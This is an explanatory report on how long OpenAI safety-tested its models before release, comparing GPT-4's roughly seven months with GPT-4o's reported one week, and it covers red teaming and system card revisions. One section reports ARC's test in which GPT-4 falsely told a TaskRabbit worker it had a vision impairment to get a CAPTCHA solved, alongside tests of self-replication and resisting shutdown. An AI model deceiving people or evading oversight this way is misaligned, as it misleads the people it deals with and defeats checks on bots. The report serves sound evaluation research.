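# How long OpenAI tested its models for safety before release, from GPT-4 to GPT-5

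## What does safety testing before a release involve, and how is its length measured?

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, tests its new AI models for dangerous abilities and harmful behaviour before releasing them to the public. Its main products are large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Further training turns them into assistants that can answer questions, write code and operate other software. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, after staff had spent more than six months on safety work following the end of training, the company wrote in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023). In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days, according to the summary by Chivers (2025) in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*.

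The six months and the days may not measure the same thing, so testing time may not have collapsed as it appears to have. Comparing OpenAI's launches mostly means finding out what each figure measures. The comparison matters because OpenAI follows a policy it calls iterative deployment, in which it releases successively stronger models early and gradually and learns from their use. Gradual release can only be a safety practice if someone checks each model well enough before it goes out.

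### From the end of training to release

Testing time is usually counted from the end of the main training run, in which the model learns to predict the next word of text from the internet. The resulting raw model contains a lot of knowledge but is awkward to use. The *GPT-4 System Card* says that the outside experts who probed GPT-4 found the raw model hard to work with, so OpenAI gave them versions with some further training. Developers save many versions of a model as they build it, called checkpoints. A checkpoint may differ a little or a lot from the version OpenAI releases, and many disputes about testing time are about which checkpoint the testers had.

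Post-training comes next. OpenAI's researchers, with help from paid contractors, shape how the model answers and what it refuses. For GPT-4, the contractors wrote examples of good answers for the model to imitate, then ranked sets of the model's answers from best to worst. OpenAI trained a second model to predict those rankings, then trained GPT-4 to give answers that the second model scored highly. OpenAI also had a copy of GPT-4 grade answers against a written rubric, and rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests and for not refusing harmless ones. The same training makes the model both safer and more pleasant to use, so nobody can cleanly divide the weeks of post-training into safety work and product work.

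In red teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make the model misbehave so that the developer can fix the faults. OpenAI uses its own staff and outside specialists in fields such as chemistry, law and cybersecurity. It has hired outside red teamers for its major launches since the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024). The organisers pick the people, decide which version of the model they get, and give them an interface and instructions. After the testing, the organisers sort the findings, which takes time because staff must decide whether an odd output breaks an existing policy or calls for a new one.

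Developers can turn red teamers' findings into repeatable tests. Red teamers working on the image generator DALL-E 3 found prompts that produced misleading or sexual pictures. OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more prompts like these, then used a GPT-4 classifier to check that the system refused or rewrote them. Staff can rerun a test like that on later models quickly and cheaply, so testing time might fall from one model to the next without the testing becoming less thorough.

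Capability evaluations test more narrowly whether the model can do a particular dangerous thing, such as help make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. OpenAI's staff run some of these under the Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for catastrophic risks, and outside groups run others. In the system card for the models o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI lists METR, a research nonprofit that measured how much the models could do on their own; Apollo Research, which looked for deception; Pattern Labs, which set hacking challenges; and government institutes in the United States and Britain.

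The score on such a test depends heavily on elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do through better prompts, tools or extra training. A model that fails a long hacking task in a bare setup may pass once testers give it software that retries failed steps and keeps track of what it has done. So a pass shows that the model has the ability, but a model that fails may have it too. In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), OpenAI recommends that testers report a result as a lower bound on the model's ability, not a ceiling, when more effort keeps improving it.

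Meanwhile, OpenAI's engineers build safeguards around the model. These include classifiers that label text or audio as permitted or forbidden, monitoring for misuse, and procedures for suspending accounts. For the voice version of GPT-4o, a separate classifier checks whether each reply is in one of the approved voices and cuts it off if it is not.

Testers then attack the safeguards to find out whether they work. OpenAI describes its red teaming of GPT-4 as a loop of testing, adding protections and testing again. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) shows this loop most clearly. Ten outside red teamers began on early checkpoints, thirty worked on checkpoints with the first safeguards, sixty-five tested improved versions, and sixty-five tested the final candidates inside the phone app that customers would use.

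Before launch, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the Preparedness Framework results and advises the company's leaders. (GPT-4 predates this arrangement, as OpenAI first published the framework in December 2023.) OpenAI then releases the model and publishes a system card, a document describing the safety tests and their results. It doesn't always release the two together. GPT-4o's card is dated 8 August 2024, nearly three months after the model's launch.

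Much of this work can overlap. Automated tests can run on checkpoints during training, and OpenAI built some of its GPT-4 tests for that purpose. While researchers train the next checkpoint, red teamers can attack an earlier one, outside labs can measure capabilities, and engineers can build monitoring tools. Only the last steps have to wait, because testers need the launch version and the Safety Advisory Group needs test results to review.

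A company can therefore shorten the calendar without dropping any tests by overlapping more of the testing with development, but more of the testing is then done on versions that are never released. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that findings on an early version may be obsolete once OpenAI improves the model or adds protections, and that versions without post-training generally don't show everything the model will be able to do. They also say early versions are worth testing because a model without safeguards reveals the underlying risk. A former technical employee told the Financial Times that testing checkpoints instead of the released model was bad practice. OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*.

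### Four ways to count

Time since training is the interval from the end of the main training run to public release. It tends to be the longest measure, but it is a poor guide to how long anybody spent testing because it includes post-training, product work and any idle weeks. It isn't a strict upper limit either, because testing can start before the run ends. OpenAI tested some GPT-4 checkpoints before the six months it advertised. The starting point is also unclear for newer models. OpenAI teaches o3 and related models to reason using a large amount of reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and training strengthens what worked. It is not obvious whether that stage belongs to the main run or to what follows.

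Tester access time runs from the day a given group of testers first gets the model to its public release. It is measured separately for each group, since one lab may have had a month and another a week before the same launch. It can be longer than the testing itself, because testers may stop before release to write up what they found. Reports of how long the testing took can also differ. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, records that OpenAI put METR's work on o3 and o4-mini at 15 days, while METR put it at three weeks.

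Time with the launch version is how long testers spent on the exact version that OpenAI released. It is often short because developers keep adjusting a model until just before release. Whether that is alarming depends on how much the last adjustment changed the model, which outsiders can rarely find out.

Tester effort is the person-hours and computing spent on testing, regardless of how many calendar days it takes. It is probably closest to what a worried reader wants to know, but little information about it is public. Computing can matter as much as people. OpenAI reported in its 2026 playbook that when the British government's AI Security Institute raised the budget for a set of hacking tests from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), performance improved by up to 59 percent and was still climbing. Limits on how much testers can use a model therefore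 matter too. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, OpenAI said that its outside testers had larger quotas than ordinary customers but still worked under explicit caps.

These numbers can differ widely for the same release. Suppose a company finishes a model's main training run on 1 January, spends the spring on post-training, and releases the model on 1 July. An outside lab gets a checkpoint on 10 June. On 27 June the company settles on the version it will release, and its staff start testing that version the same day. The chief executive could truthfully say that the company spent six months making the model safe, the lab that it had three weeks, and an employee that the released version got four days of testing.

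None of the three accounts for effort. If the lab had three people testing full time, they worked about 360 hours in the three weeks. A team of thirty could have worked 1,200 hours in one week, and a headline about the shorter testing period would have wrongly suggested that less work was done.

OpenAI dates its own adversarial testing of GPT-4's launch version to 10 March 2023, four days before the model's release, although it had tested similar versions earlier. Comparing GPT-4's "six months" with a later model's "days" may therefore mean comparing time since training with one of the shorter measures. When OpenAI announced GPT-4, it said it had spent six months "iteratively aligning" the model, which includes post-training. The Decoder, summarizing the Financial Times story, later wrote that GPT-4 had undergone six months of testing.

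### Where the evidence comes from

System cards are the most detailed record, and good evidence of which tests OpenAI ran, how the model scored and sometimes which version it tested. The o3-mini card, for example, lists the checkpoints by name. But the cards are weak evidence about anything OpenAI had reason to leave out, such as a test it planned and then dropped. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it has the final say over their contents, including the passages on outside testers' work. Their dates also need checking, because OpenAI's current web page for the o3 and o4-mini card gives the publication date as 1 March 2024, more than a year before the company released either model.

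Outside testers who publish reports have less stake in the launch than OpenAI does. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it free access to their models. When METR reports the day its access began, that date is about as reliable as any available on this subject. It establishes how long METR had access, but not what OpenAI's own staff were doing before and after.

These reports are not fully independent either. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from its contracts, which require testers to submit their work for written approval before publishing it and treat the outputs of any unreleased version as confidential. Results from an early checkpoint therefore appear to stay confidential even after the finished model is on sale. Testers who examine the released model on their own are free to publish, according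 to OpenAI's account to the Future of Life Institute. The approval requirement was still in use in 2026, when METR opened its report on a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with a notice that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the text. A complaint about short access that remains after such a review deserves some weight, but the lack of one is weak evidence that testers had enough time.

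Anonymous staff quoted in the press can say whether people felt rushed and what they would have done with another month, which neither kind of document records. The Financial Times story relies partly on people involved in the testing, who described less thorough work and too few resources. But a reader can't tell how much of the process each person saw. A specialist who gets the model for a few days may describe those days accurately but not see automated tests that have been running elsewhere for weeks. OpenAI replied along these lines, pointing to gains from automation. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but he was also in a position to know.

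Lawsuits are another source, and the easiest to misread. A complaint is one side's account, written to win the case, so its claims, including any precise figures, are only allegations. They become much better evidence if the complaint quotes internal messages or schedules, or if witnesses later confirm them under oath.

### The launches from GPT-4 to GPT-5

Each date below is when OpenAI first made the model available to the public, in some cases only to paying customers. The list leaves out updates and variants such as GPT-4 Turbo.

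| Launch | Model | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | Language model for text, with image input to follow |
| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o | Model for text, images and audio; the new voice mode came later |
| 12 September 2024 | o1-preview and o1-mini | First "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering |
| 5 December 2024 | o1 | Full version of o1-preview |
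| 31 January 2025 | o3-mini | Smaller, cheaper reasoning model |
| 27 February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | Research preview of what was then OpenAI's largest model |
| 16 April 2025 | o3 and o4-mini | Reasoning models able to use tools such as web search |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | Successor to both the GPT and the o-series models |

METR published its reports on o1-preview, GPT-4.5, o3 and GPT-5 on the day each model launched, going by the dates listed in its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. Its reports on GPT-4o and the full o1 came weeks or months after release. OpenAI released new models three times in the eleven weeks from 31 January to 16 April 2025, so it could have given each one six months of work after training only if it worked on several at once.

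## What happened in the six months before GPT-4 was released?

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. The model's system card gives only the month training ended, so the gap was between six and a half and seven and a half months. The longer figure is more likely, because OpenAI also says in the card that it had been working on the model and its launch plan since early August. The August date can only refer to the main training run, because OpenAI kept training the model for months afterwards, partly on lessons from ChatGPT, which came out at the end of November 2022.

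### Six months or eight

OpenAI has described this period several times, and neither the length nor the purpose stays quite the same.

| Where OpenAI described it | Length given | What the time was for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's launch announcement, 14 March 2023 | 6 months | "Iteratively aligning" the model |
| First public version of the system card, 15 March 2023 | Eight months | Safety research, risk assessment and iteration |
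| OpenAI's post on its approach to safety, 5 April 2023 | More than 6 months | Making the model safer and more aligned; also understanding its capabilities, benefits and risks |
| OpenAI's product page for GPT-4, undated | 6 months | Making the model safer and more aligned |
| OpenAI's current system card | Six months | Safety research, risk assessment and iteration |

The eight-month figure appears in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which includes the first public version of the system card. OpenAI later changed "eight" to "six" without giving a reason, and added a footnote about its earlier tests of checkpoints.

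The six-month and eight-month figures probably differ because two people rounded the same period of about seven months in different directions. August to March is eight months only if both of those months count in full. The six-month figure was already in the launch announcement on 14 March, when the programmer Simon Willison quoted it on his blog, so OpenAI published both figures within about a day. The company therefore doesn't seem to have lowered the figure later under pressure. Whatever the reason for the difference, nobody at OpenAI seems to have got "six months" by counting days of testing.

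OpenAI also made more important edits to the card. The first version does not include the sentence that dates OpenAI's test of the launch version to 10 March. The current card also discusses DALL-E 3, which OpenAI released in the autumn of 2023, so the company was still revising the card at least half a year after the launch. The current card is therefore not an exact record of what OpenAI had written by launch day.

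### What the outside experts did

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August and ended up with more than fifty, from thirteen fields including chemistry, nuclear risk, law, education and healthcare. Most had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and OpenAI concedes that its way of finding people probably favoured risks that academics and AI companies already had in mind. Murgia (2023) interviewed more than a dozen of them for the Financial Times article *OpenAI's red team*. One was Boru Gollo, a lawyer in Nairobi and the only African tester.

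OpenAI began the cycle of testing and fixing by guessing where the worst risks lay. The GPT-4 System Card compares two versions of the model. GPT-4-early had only enough further training to follow instructions, so its answers show the risks with minimal safeguards. GPT-4-launch, the version OpenAI released, had much more training against harmful answers. The outside experts worked with GPT-4-early, other early versions, and what OpenAI calls precursors to GPT-4-launch, but OpenAI doesn't list GPT-4-launch itself among the models they had.

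Testers assessing the risk from nuclear, biological and chemical weapons put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. In some cases GPT-4 saved them several hours of research with no loss of accuracy. OpenAI concluded that the main danger was that the model could gather public but hard-to-find information and explain it to someone without scientific training. But GPT-4's answers were often too vague to use, and the longer ones contained more mistakes. The cybersecurity experts found that it could explain flaws in short pieces of code but was poor at building attacks that exploited them. It was better at drafting phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords or money, once the tester supplied background on the target.

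Andrew White, a chemical engineer at the University of Rochester, connected GPT-4 to scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers. He told Murgia that the model had suggested a compound that could act as a chemical weapon and had found a place to make it. Murgia describes the compound as an entirely new nerve agent. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's statement in the system card that red teamers could not get the model to engineer new biochemical substances. The added tools may explain the difference, or suggesting a molecule may not count as engineering one, but neither account has enough detail to tell.

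OpenAI describes a similar experiment in the card, with a leukaemia drug as the harmless starting point. Using search and chemistry tools, GPT-4 found related compounds for sale, and the tester tried to buy one. In the first version of the card, the account ends with the supplier asking for a university or laboratory address. The current version adds that the compound then arrived at the tester's home, for reasons OpenAI could not establish. So OpenAI published at least one result of the red teaming only after the model was on sale.

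### How much testing that came to

The outside experts each spent 10 to 40 hours on the model over several months, according to Murgia. Together, the fifty of them spent 500 to 2,000 hours, which is between about three months and nearly a year of full-time work for one person. Most of those Murgia interviewed earned about $100 an hour. If all fifty did, OpenAI paid them $50,000 to $200,000 in total.

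That is not much testing for a six-month programme. Even the busiest testers averaged only about an hour and a half a week. If the hours were spread evenly over the thirteen fields, each field got between 40 and 150 hours. That is one to four weeks of one specialist's time to cover an entire field such as biological risk or cybersecurity.

The estimate excludes OpenAI's own staff, the contractors who wrote and ranked answers, and automated tests, any of which could easily have taken more hours than the outside experts did. It also assumes that the range Murgia reports held for all fifty, including organisations that may have assigned whole teams. Still, it is the only public figure for tester effort on GPT-4.

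Testing lasted long enough for the testers to see whether their findings changed anything. Lauren Kahn, who examined military uses at the Council on Foreign Relations, was surprised at first by how detailed the model's help with a cyberattack was. She and other security testers told Murgia that the answers became considerably safer over the months of testing. Many of the red teamers thought OpenAI had done a rigorous job.

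Others were less satisfied. Roya Pakzad, who studies technology and human rights, found overt stereotypes about marginalised groups even in later versions, and more invented names and numbers in Farsi than in English. OpenAI admits in the card that it designed and tested its safeguards mostly in English. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wanted much more robust testing before anyone connected such models to the internet. OpenAI was already introducing plug-ins, which let ChatGPT use outside services such as Expedia.

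### What changed in the model

OpenAI fed the experts' findings back into training. After the chemistry tests, for example, OpenAI collected extra data to teach the model to refuse requests for help in making dangerous chemicals. Prompts from the red teamers went into the training set too, although most of the prompts came from ordinary users of OpenAI's products, with their consent. To keep the model from refusing too much, OpenAI had its models rewrite forbidden requests as harmless ones that looked almost the same, and checked that GPT-4 still answered those. It also had contractors try to get round the refusals and trained the model on the results. This made jailbreaks harder but did not end them. (A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its own rules.)

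On OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-4 was 82 percent less likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to respond to requests for forbidden content. It scored 40 percent higher on tests of factual accuracy and followed OpenAI's policies 29 percent more often on sensitive subjects such as medical advice. On a public set of prompts that tend to draw out abuse, OpenAI found toxic text in 0.73 percent of GPT-4's completions, compared with 6.48 percent of GPT-3.5's.

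These improvements are large, but they don't measure what the six months achieved, because the headline figures compare GPT-4-launch with an older, weaker model. Some of the gain might have come from the main training run. To measure the effect of the six months, OpenAI would have had to compare GPT-4-launch with GPT-4-early.

One result in the launch announcement helps separate the two. On TruthfulQA, a public test that mixes true statements with tempting false ones, GPT-4 did only slightly better than GPT-3.5 before post-training, but far better after it. So for this kind of truthfulness, most of the gain seems to have come after August. But before post-training, the model's confidence in an answer generally matched its chance of being right, and OpenAI says post-training made that match worse.

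In OpenAI's side-by-side examples, GPT-4-early began listing possibilities when asked how to kill the most people with one dollar, while GPT-4-launch refused. But when asked for a way to express hatred of Jews that Twitter would not take down, GPT-4-launch still produced a sentence expressing strong dislike for "a certain group of people who follow Judaism."

### The test of whether GPT-4 could act on its own

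The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help. Its evaluation team later became METR. Three days after the launch, the team published more information on its tests of GPT-4 and of Claude, a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, in *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (2023).

ARC put GPT-4 inside a simple program that let it run code, reason step by step and hand tasks to copies of itself. The researchers then looked at whether this program, given a cloud server, a little money and an account with a language model service, could earn more money, set up copies of itself and make itself harder to shut down. They also tested it on smaller tasks, such as sending a phishing message to a particular person and hiding its traces on a server.

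In the best-known episode, GPT-4 needed someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. The worker asked whether it was a robot, and GPT-4 replied that it was a person with a vision impairment. The worker solved the puzzle.

ARC nevertheless found GPT-4 ineffective at replicating itself, but its tests had two serious limits. ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further on the task), which is one of the stronger ways to draw out a model's abilities. It also never had access to the final version, which OpenAI says could handle longer texts and was in some cases better at solving problems. Both differences are relevant to the weaknesses that had limited the earlier versions.

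In the card, published at launch, OpenAI acknowledged that ARC would need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge these risks in GPT-4-launch. OpenAI therefore released GPT-4 after a reassuring preliminary test but before the test it regarded as reliable. Six months was not long enough for OpenAI to give its main outside tester of autonomous abilities the model it was about to sell, though in hindsight GPT-4 was almost certainly too weak for this to matter.

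### The last four days

The 10 March test fits the same pattern. It took place on a Friday, and GPT-4 launched the following Tuesday, with only a weekend and Monday in between. If OpenAI's staff had found a serious new fault, they could have postponed the release or blocked certain prompts, but they could hardly have retrained the model and tested it again in that time. The test came too late to lead to many repairs, though it could serve as a last check.

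This is less alarming if the launch version was close to the ones OpenAI had already tested. OpenAI says they were similar but doesn't say how similar or when it tested the earlier ones, and ARC's experience shows that versions of GPT-4 from the same six months could differ in ways that mattered to a test. The date may also belong to just one of several sessions. OpenAI must have run the automated tests behind its published scores on the launch version too, but it gives no dates for them.

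### Was the time spent on safety or on making a product?

A sceptic can argue from OpenAI's own writing that much of the six months went on turning a raw text predictor into something people would pay for. OpenAI says in the launch announcement that the raw model needs careful prompting "to even know that it should answer the questions." In a general explanation of how it builds its models, OpenAI describes post-training as making them "safer and more usable." It lists steerability, which lets customers set the model's tone and style, among the results of the six months. OpenAI also had people compare the two models' answers to 5,214 prompts from its customers, and they preferred GPT-4's to GPT-3.5's about 70 percent of the time. That improvement mainly helps sales, and even a company that cared little about safety would have done this work.

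The six months included post-training as well as testing, so they shouldn't be counted as six months of testing, but that doesn't make the safety work incidental. Red teamers needed a model that followed instructions before they could find much. For safety, OpenAI also gave the model extra reward for refusing harmful requests and hired experts in nuclear and biological risk, and ARC tested the model. Post-training did little to make the model more capable, at least as measured by multiple-choice exams, where the versions before and after it scored equally well on average.

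Microsoft put an early version of GPT-4 into a public product five weeks before OpenAI's launch. This suggests that by early February the model was usable enough to sell, at least for search, and that OpenAI did not strictly need the last five weeks to make it work. But OpenAI may have spent those weeks on its own app, capacity or customers rather than on safety.

GPT-4 was not a finished product in August 2022. Part of the delay before its release was a choice, and part was the time the work took. This makes the word "waited" harder to defend in OpenAI's April post, which says the company waited over six months to deploy GPT-4 in order to understand it better. The wording suggests that OpenAI held back a finished product to study it.

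### Advice to wait longer

OpenAI considered a longer delay. It was worried about what it calls acceleration risk, the danger that a striking release would set off a race in which companies cut back on safety and build powerful systems sooner, and it gives this as one reason it waited six months to release GPT-4. OpenAI recruited forecasters with good records in prediction contests and asked them how changes to the launch would affect this risk. They predicted that delaying GPT-4 by another six months would reduce acceleration, and so would a quieter announcement.

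OpenAI says it had doubts about the quiet announcement because it had learned from recent launches that keeping quiet does little when people can try a striking new ability for themselves. It does not say why it rejected the delay, how many forecasters took part, or how large an effect they expected, and it calls its forecasting method experimental. The forecasters may have predicted a small benefit, and OpenAI may have reasonably judged that it was not worth a six-month delay.

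The forecast shows that OpenAI asked for outside advice on when to release GPT-4, heard that a later release would be better, at least with respect to racing, and released the model anyway. Because the forecast was about racing, it does not show that another six months would have revealed more faults in the model.

### Use before the official launch

Well before GPT-4's release on 14 March, OpenAI's staff were using it for customer support, sales, content moderation and programming, and selected companies were building products on it. Such early use is not unusual, and it probably helped to expose faults.

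Some members of the public used an early version of GPT-4 before OpenAI launched the model. On 7 February 2023 Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, opened a chatbot version of its search engine Bing to a limited group of users. On the day of OpenAI's launch, Microsoft confirmed that the chatbot had been running on an early version of GPT-4. In long conversations the chatbot had insulted some users and declared its love for a New York Times columnist, and Microsoft had capped the length of chats within two weeks of opening it. Counting to 7 February instead of the launch date shortens the time since training to between five and a little over six months. Bing also used a different version of the model, with Microsoft's own safeguards, so OpenAI's figures for GPT-4-launch don't describe the Bing chatbot.

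Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had tested a new version of Bing in India even earlier, in 2022, and that some OpenAI staff believed it contained the unreleased GPT-4. He had heard that Microsoft did this without approval from the deployment safety board, which was supposed to screen new models for major risks before the public could use them. A Microsoft spokesman at first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model. He later confirmed that Bing had mixed in some results from an early version of GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand, though it approved them afterwards.

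Kokotajlo's account was second-hand, but Microsoft had good reason to stick to its denial, so its reversal is strong evidence for his main claim. It is not known how many people in India saw the model's answers, or what safeguards were in place. The tests may have been small and harmless, but they took place during the months that OpenAI presents as its period of caution, and the body meant to approve such use in advance learned of them only after they had begun.

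### How far GPT-4 can serve as a baseline

GPT-4 is a reasonable baseline for the time between the end of training and release, which was about seven months. That figure is comparable only with later figures that also start at the end of the main training run. GPT-4 is also a reasonable example of testing in rounds, because OpenAI had enough time to retrain the model on what testers found and have some of the same testers check the result.

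GPT-4 is a poor standard for how long testers should have with a model's launch version. The only dated test of GPT-4's launch version took place four days before release, and ARC never had access to that version. If testers of a later model had only an earlier checkpoint, or had the final version for only a few days, that was consistent with what OpenAI did with GPT-4, though it may matter more for a stronger model.

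The hours that outsiders spent testing GPT-4 would be easy to exceed. Ten people working full time would pass even the upper estimate of 2,000 hours in just over five weeks. But they might still miss things that take longer to find. One GPT-4 tester later said that a dangerous ability became apparent only two months into the work.

OpenAI had to build many of its tests from scratch for GPT-4 and could reuse them for later models, which is a good reason for some of the testing to get faster. But later models could also do more, so there was more to test. OpenAI wrote in April 2023 that making future systems safe might sometimes take longer than the six months it spent on GPT-4.

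## How long was GPT-4o tested, and what was left unfinished?

OpenAI released GPT-4o, a single neural network that takes in and produces text, images and sound, on 13 May 2024, fourteen months after GPT-4. Shortly before the launch, OpenAI's staff ran the main tests for catastrophic risks in about a week. An OpenAI representative later confirmed that figure, but it covers only one part of the testing. Outside red teamers tested versions of the model from early March until late June, six weeks after the release.

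The launch was also OpenAI's first big chance to apply the Preparedness Framework, which it had published five months earlier. Staff had to carry out a new testing procedure by a date the company's leaders had already chosen.

### The week of catastrophic-risk tests

OpenAI's testers did the safety tests on GPT-4o in a single week, despite complaints from employees, The Washington Post reported in July 2024. Three people familiar with the matter told the Post that OpenAI's leaders had set the launch date, and that some of the safety team felt pressured to rush the tests to meet it. OpenAI invited staff to a party to celebrate the product before the tests had started. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three people said.

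The party shows that OpenAI's leaders had fixed a date and expected the model to pass, but not that they would have released it whatever the tests found. Employees also expected it to pass, but many were dismayed that OpenAI treated its new safety procedure as an afterthought.

OpenAI did plan for a bad result. A representative of its preparedness team, who spoke to the Post anonymously, said he realised the timing would be tight and raised it in April with the company's leaders, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. They agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

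This plan was sensible because leaders can act on a bad result more easily if they don't have to cancel a launch. It also implies that the team had tested GPT-4o before the final week. That fits the model's system card, in which OpenAI says it ran these tests throughout training and development, with "a final sweep" before launch. But the fallback could only help if the testers found a problem, and were sure enough of it, before 13 May. It would also have been little use if the earlier version had the same dangerous ability.

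The team prepared as much as it could before the model was ready. It began dry runs a few weeks before the launch so that testing could start without delay. It also booked human evaluators in several cities for hundreds of thousands of dollars, probably more than OpenAI paid all of GPT-4's outside experts. The team warned the Safety Advisory Group that the group would have limited time to analyse the results. Dry runs can save testers time, but they don't help reviewers much, because reviewers still have to wait for the results.

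The representative said the week was enough to complete the tests but admitted that the timing had been "squeezed" and this was not the best way to do it. He told the Post that his team was rethinking its whole approach. Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokesperson, said that the company "didn't cut corners" but that the launch had been stressful for its teams. She added that OpenAI had committed to allowing more time in future.

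The admissions are better evidence than the anonymous complaints, because people speaking for OpenAI had no obvious reason to exaggerate the pressure. The representative's claim that a week was enough is harder to judge. He may have meant that his team finished every test on its list, which would not necessarily have left time to follow up odd results.

### Nine days and a fixed date

Fortune published a harsher account on 1 October 2024, *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024). It reported that the teams had only nine days for their safety assessments and worked more than 20 hours a day to meet the launch date. Both details came from one anonymous source, who also said the safety teams pleaded with Murati for more time. She had sometimes delayed launches for them in the past, over the objections of OpenAI's commercial teams,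 but this time she said the date could not change.

Kahn and colleagues add that the Wall Street Journal had already reported parts of this timeline, and that multiple sources independently confirmed those parts to Fortune. The whole account is therefore unlikely to come from one disgruntled employee, although some details might.

The two reported figures, one week and nine days, could describe the same period. GPT-4o came out on Monday 13 May, and the nine days before it, from Saturday 4 May to Sunday 12 May, contain one working week with a weekend on either side. This is a guess, because neither report gives the dates of the tests. Even if it's wrong, the difference between the figures is too small to matter.

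Nine 20-hour days would be 180 hours per person, or four and a half ordinary working weeks. Few people could keep that up, so the source may have been describing only the worst days or some of the staff. Still, the testers probably did considerably more work than "one week" suggests.

Long hours are a poor substitute for more days, though, because tired people make mistakes and have less chance to notice them. Some tests also take a fixed amount of time. In one study of whether GPT-4o could change people's political opinions, OpenAI surveyed the participants again a week later. It could hardly have recruited them, waited a week and analysed the answers within nine days, so it probably did at least part of the study at another time.

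OpenAI scheduled its live demonstration for 13 May, the day before Google was due to present new AI features at its developer conference. According to Fortune's sources, OpenAI chose the deadline largely to draw attention away from Google's announcements. OpenAI denies this and says only its internal safety and readiness processes determine when it releases a model.

That denial is hard to reconcile with what the company's representative told the Post. If the company had set the date by readiness alone, he would have had little reason to arrange a fallback in April or to warn the Safety Advisory Group that its time would be limited. The company clearly had a date in mind before the final tests. The claim that it chose the date because of Google depends on anonymous sources, but it is easy to believe because the launch came one day before Google's event.

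### What the different figures measure

Published figures for GPT-4o's safety testing range from about a week to nearly four months of outside red teaming, because they cover different work by different people.

| Measure | GPT-4o | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Time since training | Unknown, but at most about seven and a half months | Inferred from the date of the newest training data, which OpenAI gives |
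| Tester access time for outside red teamers | About ten weeks before launch, and six more weeks of testing after it | OpenAI |
| Tester access time for METR and Apollo Research | Apparently none, as they began after the launch | OpenAI |
| Time with the launch version | Probably about a week | The Post and Kahn and colleagues |
| Tester effort | Unknown, though more than 100 outside red teamers took part | OpenAI |

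OpenAI says GPT-4o's training data run up to October 2023, so the main training run can't have finished before then. This sets only a loose upper limit on the time between training and release, because the run probably finished later. Most of GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021, eleven months before its training did. GPT-4o may therefore have had much less than GPT-4's seven months between training and release, but the public record doesn't show whether it did.

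The week of tests seems to be the time testers had with the launch version, because the representative described a team waiting to start as soon as it had the model. On this measure GPT-4o doesn't compare badly with GPT-4, whose only dated test of the launch version took place four days before release. OpenAI may well have spent less time on GPT-4o overall, but comparing GPT-4's six months with GPT-4o's one week doesn't show that.

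The outside red teaming for GPT-4o was broader than GPT-4's. About twice as many people took part. They came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages between them, while GPT-4's testers mostly had ties to English-speaking Western countries. The GPT-4o testers looked for violent and illegal content, false information, invasions of privacy, fraud and help with self-harm, among other things. Several scientists tested what the model could do in their own fields.

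However, those were not ten weeks of testing the product that OpenAI launched in May. Every version the red teamers used could speak, and OpenAI asked them to concentrate on the safeguards for spoken conversation. The May version answered only in text. Some of what they learned must also have applied to text, since the same network produces both speech and text. But OpenAI doesn't date the four phases of the red teaming, so it is unclear how much of the work came before the launch.

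### What was unfinished on launch day

Holding back the new voice mode was probably OpenAI's best safety decision of the launch. During testing, the model occasionally imitated the voice of the person talking to it. In one recording, it shouts "No!" and then continues in a voice similar to the red teamer's. OpenAI restricted the model to voices it had made with actors and built a classifier to enforce the restriction.

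Further training improved other behaviour. An early version refused to identify a person from their voice in 83 percent of the cases where it should have, and the released version refused in 98 percent. OpenAI also tested how the model handled questions about a speaker's personal traits. It was supposed to refuse to guess how intelligent someone is, for example, but could describe an accent if it hedged. The share of these questions it handled correctly rose from 60 to 84 percent.

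OpenAI put off the voice feature until the autumn so that safety testing could continue, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni in just one week*. The delay gave the newest and least familiar part of GPT-4o months of extra testing. When the system card came out on 8 August, only a limited group of users had voice mode. OpenAI reports anecdotal evidence that the safeguards still worked less well when there was background noise or an echo, or when someone interrupted the model.

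The text model didn't get that extra time. According to Kahn and colleagues, OpenAI had not fully finished or verified its safety testing when it launched GPT-4o, although the safety team had preliminarily assessed the model as safe. This seems to contradict the representative, who said the week was enough to complete the tests. Both accounts could be true if the team had run all the tests but had not finished checking the results.

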